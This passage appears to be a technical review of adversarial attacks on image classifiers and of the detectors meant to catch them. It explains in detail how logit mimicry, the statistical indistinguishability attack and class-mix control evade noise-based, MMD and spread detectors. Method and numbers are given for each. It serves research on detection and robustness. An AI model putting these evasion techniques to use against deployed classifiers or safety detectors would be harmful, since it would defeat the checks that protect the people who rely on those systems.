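Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a test that catches both over-optimised images and images that stop at the decision boundary. They add random noise to an image and measure how its logits change. The noise barely changes the logits of clean images, but it tends to move those of attacked images back towards the true class. Five months later, *Are Odds Really Odd?* by Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran described an attack on this test. The attack copies the average logits of clean images of the target class, both with and without noise.

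### What noise does to an attacked image

An attack computes its perturbation for one exact set of pixel values. Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks overfit to those values, so that random noise partly undoes their effect. The noise rarely restores the correct label, however. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the true class gained probability faster than any other class as they added noise, but on average it never became the most probable. They therefore use noise to measure the image rather than to correct the label directly.

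The attacked images were fragile because they lay in a narrow cone of the wrong class, with the true class around it on most sides. Roth and colleagues ruled out closeness to a boundary as the cause. The attacked images were slightly further from the nearest boundary than clean ones (0.37 against 0.27 in the ℓ2 norm). On the straight line from a clean image to its PGD version, the label changed 43% of the way along on average, so more than half of the perturbation came after the boundary.

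The test compares the predicted class y with every other class z. For each z, it measures how far noise η shifts the logits from y towards z:

$$g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(Z(x+\eta)_z - Z(x+\eta)_y) - (Z(x)_z - Z(x)_y)\big]$$

Some pairs of classes are easily confused, so a shift that is normal from dog to cat may be extraordinary from dog to truck. Roth and colleagues therefore subtract the average shift μ for that pair on clean training images and divide by the standard deviation σ. The test rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any class z:

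$$\frac{g_{y,z}(x) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}} \ge \tau_{y,z}$$

Three invented images are all labelled "dog". The average clean shift towards "cat" is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is 3.

| Image | Dog's lead over cat | Average lead with noise | Shift towards cat | Standardised shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a dog | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Accepted |
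| Cat after a PGD attack | 20 | 12 | 8 | 7.5 | Rejected |
| Cat moved just past the boundary | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | 3.6 | Rejected |

With ten classes there are 90 thresholds. Roth and colleagues chose them using held-out images to catch as many attacks as possible while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean images. The held-out images included adversarial ones, so the thresholds depended on an attack, although Roth and colleagues call the test attack-agnostic.

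On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of attacked images on a wide residual network and rejected 0.2% of clean ones. On a small four-layer network, the rates were 93.8% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, at a budget of 2/255, it detected at least 99.6% of attacked images. The shifts also indicate which class the attacker started from. Roth and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them, which raised the wide network's accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.2 percentage points.

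### Why their own adaptive attack fell short

Roth and colleagues also evaluated the defence against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label would remain under added noise. The test still detected 71.4% of these images on the wide network, while rejecting 4.5% of clean ones.

Tramèr and colleagues explain this by splitting the shift into the two leads in the table, the lead without noise minus the lead with noise. A PGD image has a large shift because its lead without noise is abnormally high. A minimum-norm image has an ordinary or small lead without noise, but loses it when noise is added. Averaging the PGD loss over noisy copies fixes only the weakness under noise. The lead without noise stays abnormally high, so the test still detects the image. The 71.4% therefore measures how well the test handles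 an attack that addresses only one of the two leads. To pass, an image needs an ordinary lead without noise and has to keep most of it when noise is added.

### Copying the class average

The attack by Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, which they call logit mimicry, aims for both at once. The attacker first prepares two averages for each class t, over clean images that the network labels t:

$$\mu_t = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,C(x)=t}\,[Z(x)] \qquad\qquad \tilde\mu_t = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,C(x)=t,\;\eta}\,[Z(x+\eta)]$$

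Each class has two profiles of typical logits, one without noise and one with it. To make the classifier label a cat image as a dog, the attack changes the image, within the budget, to reduce two distances together: from Z(x′) to the dog profile μ, and from Z(x′+η) to the noisy dog profile. It doesn't need a separate term for misclassification, because "dog" has the highest logit in an image whose logits match the dog profile.

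The Carlini–Wagner parameter κ sets only one difference between logits, whereas a profile sets all ten logits. An attack aimed at a profile therefore has to lower a top logit that is too high, even when its lead over the runner-up is normal. It also has to reproduce the class's usual similarities to other classes. If clean dog images have a higher cat logit than truck logit on average, an image attacked to match the dog profile should too.

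The experiment used a ResNet-56 trained normally on CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 50 attack steps. More than 99% of the attacks succeeded. Hosseini and colleagues probed each image with 256 noisy copies, at several noise levels. At a noise level of 0.1 (5% of the pixel range, which runs from −1 to 1) and a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate was 96.6% for the comparison attack and 0.3% for mimicry. They also built a stronger version of the test, which replaces the thresholds with a trained classifier.

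The detector rejected 0.3% of the attacked images and 1% of the clean images, so by this measure the attacked images looked more typical than the clean ones.

Tramèr and colleagues reached a similar result with a different target. For each class, they picked one clean image and ran PGD to match its logits, ignoring noise at first. On Roth's wide network at 8/255, every attack fooled the classifier, and the test detected 17% of the images with one type of noise and 10% with ten. When they also matched the target logits on noisy copies, detection fell to zero. Most of the gain over Roth's adaptive attack therefore came from targeting the logits of a clean image.

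These attacks need full access to the network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested Roth's defence against weaker attackers, who could only query it or work from a substitute network. The defence's average improvement was 19.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 2.32% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

Researchers still use logit stability as a signal, usually together with others. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) replaces random noise with up to six learned image transformations, tuned on clean images to change the features in earlier layers while barely moving the logits. Its detector then compares the two changes on each incoming image. An image made to match a class profile under random noise need not match it under these transformations, but an attacker who knows them could add them to the loss in the same way as noise.

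### The comparison attack and the budget

The 96.6% in the mimicry experiment comes from an attack with κ = 50, which is more than twice the lead of nine in ten clean images in *ADS-C*. Even allowing for differences in scale between networks, a target this high strongly favours drift, so the comparison attack was close to the worst choice for evading a detector that uses logits.

An attack with a smaller κ would not necessarily have escaped detection. Roth and colleagues caught 91.6% of images from the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack while rejecting 4.8% of clean ones. An attack with κ set near the normal lead for the target class would be a fairer comparison. Its images would have an ordinary lead when no noise is added, so the remaining difference from mimicry would show how much the other logits and the noisy profile matter. The drop from 96.6% to 0.3% combines the effects of the lead, the other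 logits and the noisy profile.

There is some evidence that the test is weaker against attacks that drift less. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) tried it against a targeted PGD attack on a ResNet-50 at ε = 0.02, about 5/255. To catch 95% of the attacked images, the test had to reject 56% of clean ones. Their network, loss and budget all differed from Roth's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of drift. It does show that the test can perform poorly against ordinary PGD, which is not designed to imitate clean logits.

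The budget matters as much as the baseline. Roth and colleagues say they chose 8/255 as the smallest value at which almost all of their attacks succeeded, partly because excessively strong attacks are easier to detect. That is still much more than an attack usually needs on an undefended network. Kaya and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, on a ResNet-50 they had trained without adversarial training. It succeeded on 79% of images at ε = 0.005 and 99% at 0.01, or about 2.6/255. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports an average smallest perturbation of 0.006 on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, about a fifth of the 8/255 (0.031) budget.

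If Hosseini's ResNet-56 was similarly fragile, most images needed only a fraction of the budget to change their label, and the attack could use the rest to adjust the logits. The attack succeeded over 99% of the time, so the extra requirement prevented almost no attacks at 8/255. This doesn't show how small a perturbation could have met the requirement, because the success rate at this budget would be the same whether the minimum was 0.007 or 0.03.

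The result also may not carry over to adversarially trained networks. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried to change one photograph so that a ResNet-50 would represent it like another, while limiting the ℓ2 norm of the change. They compared outputs of the layer just before the logits. On normally trained networks, they got close to the target's representation with an image that looked almost identical to the original. On adversarially trained networks, a close match required a much larger budget than the one used in training, and the changed image had taken on visible features of the target.

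Tramèr and colleagues infer from this that their logit-matching attack would probably fail on a robust network, and they leave open how well Roth's test would work there. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because matching ten logits is easier than matching a whole layer. Seguin and colleagues also found that robust networks tend to have small leads on clean images, so matching a class profile on such a network would require a smaller lead. The attacker would still have to change the label first, which is the harder step on a robust network.

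### Retraining the detector

Hosseini and colleagues next trained a detector on mimicry examples. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 62.7% of them, so the attack had left some trace in the logits. When they gave the attacker access to this detector and had the attack evade it directly, detection fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining and attacking, the detector caught 2.9%. Both figures are below its false positive rate.

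One possible explanation for the initial 62.7% is that the attack pushes every cat, truck or ship it turns into a "dog" toward the same ten average logits, while the logits of real dogs vary. The detector may have learned to recognize this lack of variation, but the detection rates alone aren't enough to tell whether it learned this or some other trace.

With several logits, a detector can flag a single image because its logits are too close to the average. Suppose ten logits vary independently with the same normal spread, and call the root-mean-square distance from the average the typical distance. Only 0.9% of clean images would then lie within half the typical distance, so a detector could reject everything in that region and lose almost no clean images. With a 5% false positive rate, it could reject everything within 63% of the typical distance. With only one logit, 38% of clean images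 would lie within half the typical distance, and the rule would be useless. Real logits are correlated, so they fall somewhere between these cases.

This interpretation also explains the 0.3%. Roth's thresholds reject only unusually large shifts, and an image near both averages has an ordinary shift. They would therefore reject images clustered around the averages less often than clean images, some of which have large shifts by chance. A classifier trained on mimicry examples can instead learn that outputs near the average are suspicious.

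Spread is also a strong signal in the batch tests by Zhou and colleagues. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, a leading test based on averages detected only 29% of adversarial batches of ten, while a test of spread alone detected all of them. The adversarial images were more spread out than the clean ones, which is the opposite of what mimicry should produce. However, the spread test responds to a difference in either direction.

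They also measured detection when the attacker targets the test. Detection by spread alone fell from 100% to 19% for batches of ten, and to 61% for batches of fifty. Detection by a second test, which compares how features vary when noise is added, fell less, from 49% to 39% for batches of ten. Together, the two tests still caught 82% of adaptive batches of ten. Zhou and colleagues suggest that attackers can suppress an abnormal spread fairly easily, but find it harder to make features stable under noise while keeping the wrong label. The drop for spread alone resembles the fall from 62.7% to 1.7% in the mimicry experiment, where an attacker could have evaded the retrained detector by leaving each image slightly away from the average.

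The detector could instead have learned to spot images that don't fully match their target profile. Fifty steps may not be enough for every image, and the remaining error could have a pattern, such as a cat logit that stays slightly too high in images that started as cats. A trained detector could pick this up and an adaptive attack could remove it, so the later rounds fit both explanations. A further test could separate them by giving each attacked image a different clean image as its target and training a new detector on the results. First-round detection should fall well below 62.7% if missing spread was the main trace, but stay about the same if the trace was an incomplete match.

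## Attacks that match the distribution of many clean examples

A detector that examines images one at a time can accept every image in a set that is abnormal as a whole. Suppose a network's dog logits on clean dog images average 15, with a standard deviation of 5. An attacker produces 100 images whose dog logits have the same spread but average 16.5. Any rule that accepts nearly all clean dogs will accept nearly all of these too. But the average of 100 clean dogs has a standard error of 5/√100 = 0.5, so the attacked average is three standard errors too high. With 1,000 images, it would be more than nine standard errors too high.

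A set of images can also have an unusual spread of outputs or an unusual mix of predicted classes. If the defender examines many images together, the attacker faces a stricter output constraint, because the outputs for the whole set must look like those for a random sample of clean images.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the usual statistic for comparing such sets with clean ones, starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs a and b are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

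$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 when the outputs are identical, 0.61 when they are σ apart and almost 0 when they are more than 4σ apart. For n clean outputs x and m incoming outputs y,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, outputs are about as similar to the other set as to their own, so the terms roughly cancel.

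With σ = 2, two clean top logits of 14 and 16 have a similarity of exp(−4/8) = 0.607. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the average similarity within the clean set is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803.

| Incoming logits | Similarity within clean set | Within incoming set | Between the sets | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 42 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.000 | 1.61 |
| 15, 15 | 0.803 | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.04 |

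MMD² is large for the over-optimised pair but tiny for the identical pair, even though identical outputs are suspicious because real logits vary. The permutation test described earlier doesn't help. If the defender pools 14, 16, 15 and 15 and splits them into {14, 15} and {15, 16} instead, MMD² is 0.20, which is higher than for the suspicious split.

For the pair 40 and 42, both alternative splits give 0.39, so the real split has the highest value of the three. But it would rank first by chance one time in three, so two outputs per set are too few for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Such a test needs at least four outputs per set, which allow 35 splits.

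The formula above is the biased estimator, which includes each output's similarity to itself. The detectors below mostly use an unbiased version that leaves these similarities out. This version can be negative, and it gives −0.16 for the pair 15 and 15.

The result also depends on σ. With σ = 0.5, the identical pair gives 1.23, more than the 1.00 for the pair 40 and 42. But with a kernel this narrow, almost any two different numbers count as unrelated, and even {13, 17}, which could easily be another clean sample, gives 0.86. A common compromise is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between outputs.

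*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to sets of images and found that it rose strongly for most attacks on MNIST. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the MMD test needed at least 50 to 100 examples from each attack and class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with targeted examples from their own attack and reported that the test was not effective.

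Later detectors apply MMD to features, the values a network computes in its internal layers. The best known is SAMMD, from *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020). It uses features from the layer just before the logits and tunes its kernel on half of the images it receives.

Kaya and colleagues tested SAMMD on a ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10. They gave each of three standard attacks the smallest budget at which it nearly always succeeded. SAMMD detected every set of 30 PGD images. Keeping the perturbations small did not make a set typical of clean images, since SAMMD also detected every set of 40 images from DDN, a minimum-norm attack. DDN's perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.18, about a tenth of the 1.74 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits.

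### Optimising a whole set at once

To evade such detectors, Kaya and colleagues developed the statistical indistinguishability attack, or SIA. It perturbs a batch of 250 images together and minimises

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\; X_0+\Delta) \;+\; \sum_j L(x_j+\delta_j,\; T_j)$$

Here X₀ is the batch of original images, Δ is the set of their perturbations δⱼ, and Tⱼ is the wrong class that the attacker wants for image j. The first term is the MMD between the attacked images and a guide set X_g of clean images, measured on the features of layer i. The second is the targeted cross-entropy loss. The attacker chooses guide images whose predicted classes match the targets, so that the features of a cat image with the target class "dog" move towards those of real dog images. To avoid overfitting to one guide set, the attack averages the MMD over three.

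The between-set part of the MMD term pulls attacked outputs towards clean ones, and the within-set part pushes attacked outputs away from each other. In the example above, the attacked logits are 15 and 15 and the clean ones are 14 and 16. Spreading the attacked logits to 14.5 and 15.5 lowers MMD² from 0.04 to 0.02, and spreading them to 14 and 16 lowers it to zero. Logit mimicry doesn't push attacked outputs apart, since its loss is lowest when every image's logits equal the class average.

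The median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between the outputs, also helps the attacker. With σ = 2, moving a logit from 40 to 39 barely changes its similarity to a logit of 16, so the attack would have almost no gradient to follow. With σ at the median distance, many of the similarities are far from zero and the gradient is useful from the start.

The weight γ sets how much typicality matters relative to changing the label. Targeted cross-entropy works well here because its gradient shrinks after the label has changed, so the MMD term then dominates the updates to the image.

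Kaya and colleagues ran SIA for 200 PGD steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, or nearly 8/255. Each step took 30–40% longer than an ordinary PGD step. Generating 1,000 adversarial images with SIA took ten minutes on one graphics card, compared with a minute and a half for their 50-step PGD.

### Matching one layer or all of them

Kaya and colleagues first applied the MMD term only to the layer just before the logits, the 17th by their count. SAMMD, which examines the same layer, then flagged only 1% of sets of 100 images. The researchers also built a separate MMD detector for each layer of the network, and the detectors up to the 14th layer still flagged 80% to 100% of the sets.

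Matching clean features at a late layer does not force the features at earlier layers to match. Each layer discards information, so many different early-layer patterns can lead to the same final features. An altered photograph of a cat can produce the final features of a dog photograph even though its earlier features are ones that no clean dog photograph produces.

Matching an early layer also failed. When SIA targeted the 5th layer, detection there fell to 3% but stayed at 100% at the 14th. This is more surprising because the complete output of the 5th layer determines everything the network computes afterwards. If the attacked images had exactly the clean distribution there, they would also have it at the 14th, so the match must have been incomplete. One likely reason is that the detectors average features over positions in the image before comparing sets, and an attack can match these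 averages without matching the full features. A test on 100 images can also miss small differences that later layers amplify.

Attacking the 8th layer also defeated detection at the 11th. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the two layers working at the same image scale.

They then summed the MMD terms of all layers with equal weights. With γ = 32, the attack succeeded on 97% of images, and no layer's detector flagged more than 3% of sets of 100 images.

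These images also passed a test that SIA had not optimised against. Kaya and colleagues trained a new classifier at each layer to tell 300 attacked images from 300 clean ones, then checked whether it did better than chance on fresh images. At the layer where it worked best, this test flagged 6% of sets, about as many as the MMD detectors did.

### Copying one clean image at a time

An older method, the feature-level attack of Sabour and colleagues, pairs each attacked image with a different clean image of the target class, called a guide, and minimises the squared distance between the two images' features. Because the guides differ, the set of attacked images should have their natural variety.

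When Kaya and colleagues aimed this attack at the 14th or 17th layer, the detector at that layer flagged none of the sets, but in both cases another layer's detector flagged all of them. When they aimed it at the 11th layer, the detector there flagged every set. Attacking all the layers together did not evade detection either. The detectors flagged 78% of the sets on average across layers, and the most sensitive layer's detector again flagged every set.

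Two images can be close at one layer and far apart at another. For each of a set of clean ship photographs, Kaya and colleagues ranked clean horse photographs by their distance from it at different layers. The rankings at the 2nd and 5th layers agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.77, but the correlation between the 2nd and 14th layers was only 0.16. Keeping an image close to a single horse photograph at every layer therefore imposes conflicting requirements.

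SIA only has to make the set of adversarial images match the clean images as a whole, so a single image can resemble different clean images at different layers. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the attack made the classifier label an image of a candle as "bow tie". The nearest clean image was an orange at the 7th layer, a lampshade at the 12th and a bow tie only at the 17th. Clean images can also resemble other classes at some layers. The nearest neighbour of a clean image of a sports car was a teapot at two of the early layers.

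SIA also worked against detectors that examine single images. One of these rejects an image if its features lie in a region where clean features are rare. To catch 95% of attacked images, it had to reject 40% of clean images when the attack was PGD and 95% when the attack was SIA, which is no better than guessing. For the noise test by Roth and colleagues, the share of clean images rejected rose from 56% to 88%, although SIA never used noisy copies.

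### What typicality cost in success

Kaya and colleagues varied γ while keeping the budget at 0.03 and matching all layers.

| Weight γ | Attack success rate | Sets of 300 that SAMMD detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

With a weight of 1, detection had already fallen to 20% and every attack still succeeded. Raising the weight to 32 lowered the success rate by three percentage points, and raising it to 128 lowered it by another 39. If the defender discards every set that SAMMD flags, the attacker's overall success rate is the original rate multiplied by the share of sets that escape detection. This is 80% for a weight of 1, 91% for 32 and 58% for 128, so an attacker would choose a weight near 32.

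The 0.3% at the highest weight needs care because Kaya and colleagues drew the test sets from all the images they made, including the 42% of attempts that failed at this weight. The figure is also far below the 5% false-alarm rate that the test allows. The attack may have brought the set closer to the clean average than a random clean sample would be, as with the logits 15 and 15.

SIA made the attacked sets much harder to detect, but not identical to clean ones. With 1,000 images to tune its kernel and another 1,000 for the test, SAMMD detected 78% of the sets, with 4% false alarms. The best single-layer detector caught only 27% with 1,000 images. The MMD² that arises by chance between two clean sets is inversely proportional to the number of images, so needing about 1,000 images where 50 were enough for ordinary attacks suggests that SIA cut the squared discrepancy to roughly a twentieth.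 A defender who needs 2,000 attacked images to detect the attack will also have let many of them through by then.

On a VGG-16, SIA succeeded on 94% of images, and SAMMD detected 28% of sets of 300. All three architectures tested on Tiny-ImageNet were easier to attack. SIA succeeded on 100% of images, and SAMMD detected at most 2% of the sets.

The attacker also needed to know the network to match the clean distribution. When the attacker made the images on one ResNet-50 and tested them on another, 46% still succeeded. However, the detector for the most sensitive layer flagged 84% of 100-image sets on the second network, compared with 3% on the first.

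### Budget and typicality together

Kaya and colleagues also measured the detectability of AutoAttack, which has no output constraint, at three budgets on the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. The last three columns give the share of 100-image sets that the detectors at three of the layers flagged.

| ε | Attack success rate | 5th layer | 11th layer | 17th layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 79% | 10% | 36% | 4% |
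| 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Doubling the budget from 0.01 to 0.02 raised success by only one percentage point, but it moved the features further from normal, and detection at the 17th layer rose from 10% to 64%. An attacker concerned only with a detector at that layer could have used a smaller budget and no output constraint. That approach would not have evaded detectors at the middle layers. At ε = 0.01 the 11th layer's detector flagged every set, compared with 2% under SIA at ε = 0.03.

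On an adversarially trained network, there is less budget to spare. Kaya and colleagues attacked one that Mądry's group had published.

| Attack | ε | Attack success rate | Sets of 300 that SAMMD detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.03 | 42% | 100% |
| SIA | 0.03 | 42% | 37% |
| SIA | 0.07 | 82% | 46% |

At a budget of 0.03, PGD and SIA had the same success rate, so the output constraint did not make SIA less successful in this comparison. But SAMMD always detected PGD and missed most of the SIA sets, a difference that an evaluation reporting only success and budget would not show.

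The attack was easier to detect on the robust network than on the ordinary one, where SAMMD detected only 6% of the sets at the same budget while 97% of the attacks succeeded. As the last section explained, changing the label and matching another class's features are both harder on a robust network.

Raising the budget to 0.07, about 18/255, nearly doubled the success rate to 82%, but detection also rose slightly. A larger budget may still help make outputs more typical, because more of the images in the second test had changed class and Kaya and colleagues report only one combination of success and detection at each budget. With a larger γ, the attacker could probably have lowered detection by accepting a success rate below 82%. These results show that SIA can evade detection on a robust network, but not how much of the budget is needed to change the label and how much to make the output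 typical.

### How often each class appears

An attack can also change how often the classifier predicts each class. If the classifier labels most altered images "dog", a defender can notice the excess of dogs without looking at the logits. Kaya's detectors are designed to exclude this signal, because a clean set might also contain only dogs. They compare the incoming set with clean images that have the same mix of predicted classes.

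Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, developed a way to control the mix. The attacker chooses each image's target class at random, using a table of probabilities T. The entry T_ij is the probability of sending an image of class i to class j. If p is the original mix of classes and q is the mix the attacker wants, the table must satisfy

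$$\sum_i p_i\,T_{ij} = q_j \quad \text{for every class } j$$

The attacker wants a table that satisfies this and has small diagonal entries T_ii, because those entries represent the images that keep their correct label. Finding such a table is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

Suppose a classifier's input images are 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% trucks, and an attacker wants to keep that mix in the predictions while making every prediction wrong. The attacker can make the classifier label all dogs and trucks as cats, 60% of the cats as dogs, and the other 40% of the cats as trucks. Every prediction is then wrong, but the mix is still 50% cat, 30% dog and 20% truck.

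If cats make up 60% of the traffic, an attacker who preserves the class mix cannot change every label. Even if every dog and truck is labeled "cat", they are only 40% of the images, so another 20% of all images must be cats that keep their label. In general, when one class has a share p above one half, the attacker can change at most 2(1 − p) of the labels, which is 2% at p = 0.99. Checking class frequencies in heavily unbalanced traffic severely limits the attacker, however large the perturbation budget.

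Vadillo and colleagues did not test unbalanced problems, which they name as future work. They tried 100 randomly chosen target class distributions on spoken commands from twelve equally common classes, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to images. Not every image can be perturbed into every class within the budget, and three of their four methods use sample inputs to estimate which class changes are possible.

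At one of the larger perturbation budgets, the attack could fool the classifier on at most 87.5% of inputs. Three of the four methods came within half a percentage point of that limit. The fourth reproduced the target mix most accurately but fooled the classifier on only 79.7% of inputs.

The three methods that used sample inputs missed each class's target share by about 0.03 on average, a sizeable error when the average share is 1/12, or 0.083. With 500 inputs, chance alone would move a share of that size by only about 0.012, so a defender who observed that many could often notice the difference. Vadillo and colleagues found that the original, even mix of classes was easier to reproduce than many of the random mixes.

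Controlling the mix doesn't make any single input harder to detect, as they point out. An attacker who wants both could use their table to choose the targets and SIA to make the outputs typical within each predicted class.

### USAD and tests that measure spread

The logits 15 and 15 showed a weakness of MMD. USAD, the detector by Zhou and colleagues, adds a direct measure of spread, which is the average similarity of each output to itself minus the average similarity between different outputs. This is 1 − 0.607 = 0.393 for the clean logits 14 and 16, and 1 − 1 = 0 for the identical pair. The test statistic is the squared difference between these two values, 0.155.

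For the logits 40 and 42, the spread is also 0.393, so the statistic is zero. The spread test cannot detect a set that has shifted by 26 logits without changing shape, which MMD detects easily. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that USAD does not target pure shifts. They tried adding MMD, but it lowered detection at the smallest budgets, from 77% to 61% of batches at ε = 1/255.

USAD's second component makes 200 slightly noisy copies of each image, records how the features vary across them, and applies an MMD-type comparison to these patterns of variation. This resembles Roth and colleagues' noise test, applied to a batch. USAD combines its two components, giving less weight to what they have in common.

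Under the adaptive attack described in the last section, USAD's detection rate rose from 82% for batches of ten to 99.8% for batches of twenty and 100% for batches of thirty. These results look much better for the defender than those of Kaya and colleagues, but the attacks differed in ways that favour the detector:

- Zhou's PGD attacks took five steps, while SIA took 200.
- Zhou's attack added the evasion term with no adjustable weight. Kaya and colleagues searched weights up to 128, and with a weight of 1 SAMMD still detected 20% of their sets.
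- Zhou's attack maximised untargeted cross-entropy, which continues to work against the evasion term after the label has changed.

A second adaptive test supports this reading. Zhou and colleagues adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to evade their detector, USAD, with κ = 0 and 200 steps per image. USAD then caught only 44.8% of batches of fifty. The attack needed very little distortion, with an average ℓ2 perturbation norm of 0.072. PFD, a recent detector that examines single images, caught none of the images from its own version of this attack.

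An attacker can also evade USAD by sending fewer attacked images. Zhou and colleagues mixed ordinary PGD images at 8/255 into batches of clean ones and compared each batch with 100 clean reference images.

| Attacked share of the batch | Batches of 50 that USAD flagged | Batches of 1,000 that USAD flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% |

Their analysis shows that halving the attacked share requires about four times as much data for the same detection rate. Larger batches have a limited benefit, because the precision of the comparison depends on nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m is the batch size. With n = 100, raising m from 50 to 1,000 increases this value from 33 to 91, and it cannot exceed 100 however large the batch is. The defender would therefore also have to collect more reference images.

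The test responds to any difference in the features it measures, including harmless ones, and a larger reference pool makes this problem more apparent. Zhou and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the spread component flagged 9.8% of the clean batches and the noise component flagged 7.8%. When they raised the thresholds until only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, the test still detected more than 99% of ordinary PGD batches, but they did not repeat this check with adaptive attacks.

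The diluted PGD images had no constraint on the classifier's outputs. When they made up 2% of the traffic, the batch test still usually failed to detect them, but many would probably have logits extreme enough for a detector that examines single images to reject them.

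## How much more perturbation the output constraint requires

At a budget of 8/255, an attack with an output constraint can succeed almost every time on an ordinary network, but that success rate doesn't show how much more perturbation the constraint required. Measuring that requires comparing the smallest perturbation that changes the label with the smallest one that also satisfies the constraint.

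### The true cost cannot be negative

For a given image, let M be the set of perturbations that cause a misclassification, and let T be the set of perturbations whose outputs satisfy the constraint. A constrained attacker can only use perturbations that are in both sets. Then

$$\min_{\delta \in M \cap T} \lVert\delta\rVert \;\ge\; \min_{\delta \in M} \lVert\delta\rVert$$

because every candidate on the left is also a candidate on the right, and removing candidates cannot lower the minimum. The same reasoning applies at a fixed budget. If some typical, misclassified version of an image lies within ε, then some misclassified version lies within ε. The best possible success rate with the constraint therefore cannot exceed the best possible rate without it.

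Both statements describe the same curve. *AttackBench* (2024) points out that the median perturbation of a minimum-norm attack is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. More generally, the best success rate at budget ε is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is at most ε. An output constraint can only shift this curve to the right. Suppose five images need perturbations of size 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to change their labels, and the constraint adds 2 to each.

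| Budget | Success without the constraint | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

The output constraint requires the same amount of extra perturbation in every row, but at a budget of 7 it doesn't change the success rate. The logit mimicry experiment, which succeeded 99% of the time at 8/255 on an undefended network, probably resembles the last row.

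### How a measured cost can be negative

The inequality holds for true minima, which attacks only approximate. *AttackBench* notes that the usual metrics don't show how far an attack's results are from the best possible ones. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured this gap on an MNIST digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons each, which was small enough to analyse exactly. Their verification tool either proves that no misclassified image exists within a given distance or finds one. They used it in a binary search over distances to find the minimum.

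They tried this for 90 combinations of image and target class, and the search finished for 38 of them in the ℓ∞ norm. The true minimum averaged 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. It was about 12% smaller on average, but 30% or 40% smaller in many cases. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest misclassified image and then settled on a more distant one. Starting with a small step towards the true minimum helped, but random starting steps made little difference.

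An output constraint also changes the direction in which an attack starts, so by luck the constrained attack can find a smaller perturbation than the unconstrained attack did. That perturbation is also valid for the unconstrained attack, so an evaluator should count it as a result for both. If the two attacks' perturbation sizes differ by only a few per cent, the difference may come entirely from the search.

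Comparing a constrained attack with PGD can also make the constraint appear to reduce the perturbation needed, because PGD keeps using its budget after the label has changed. A constrained attack that stops soon after crossing the decision boundary will produce much smaller perturbations, but so would an ordinary minimum-norm attack.

The search method can also make a constraint appear to require much more perturbation than it does. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that blurs each image before classifying it. Adversarial examples made without regard to the blur needed three times the distortion to remain adversarial after blurring. When they included the blur in the network they attacked, the distortion did not increase.

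### Upper and lower limits on the margin

If a linear classifier gives the wrong class a margin of −15 on the clean image and its weight vector w has an ℓ2 length of 5, the most efficient perturbation moves along w and raises the margin by 5 per unit of distance. Reaching a margin of m therefore takes a distance of (15 + m)/5.

| Margin required of the wrong class | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Extra perturbation |
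|---|---|---|
| 0 (the decision boundary) | 3 | |
| Between 0 and 20 | 3 | 0% |
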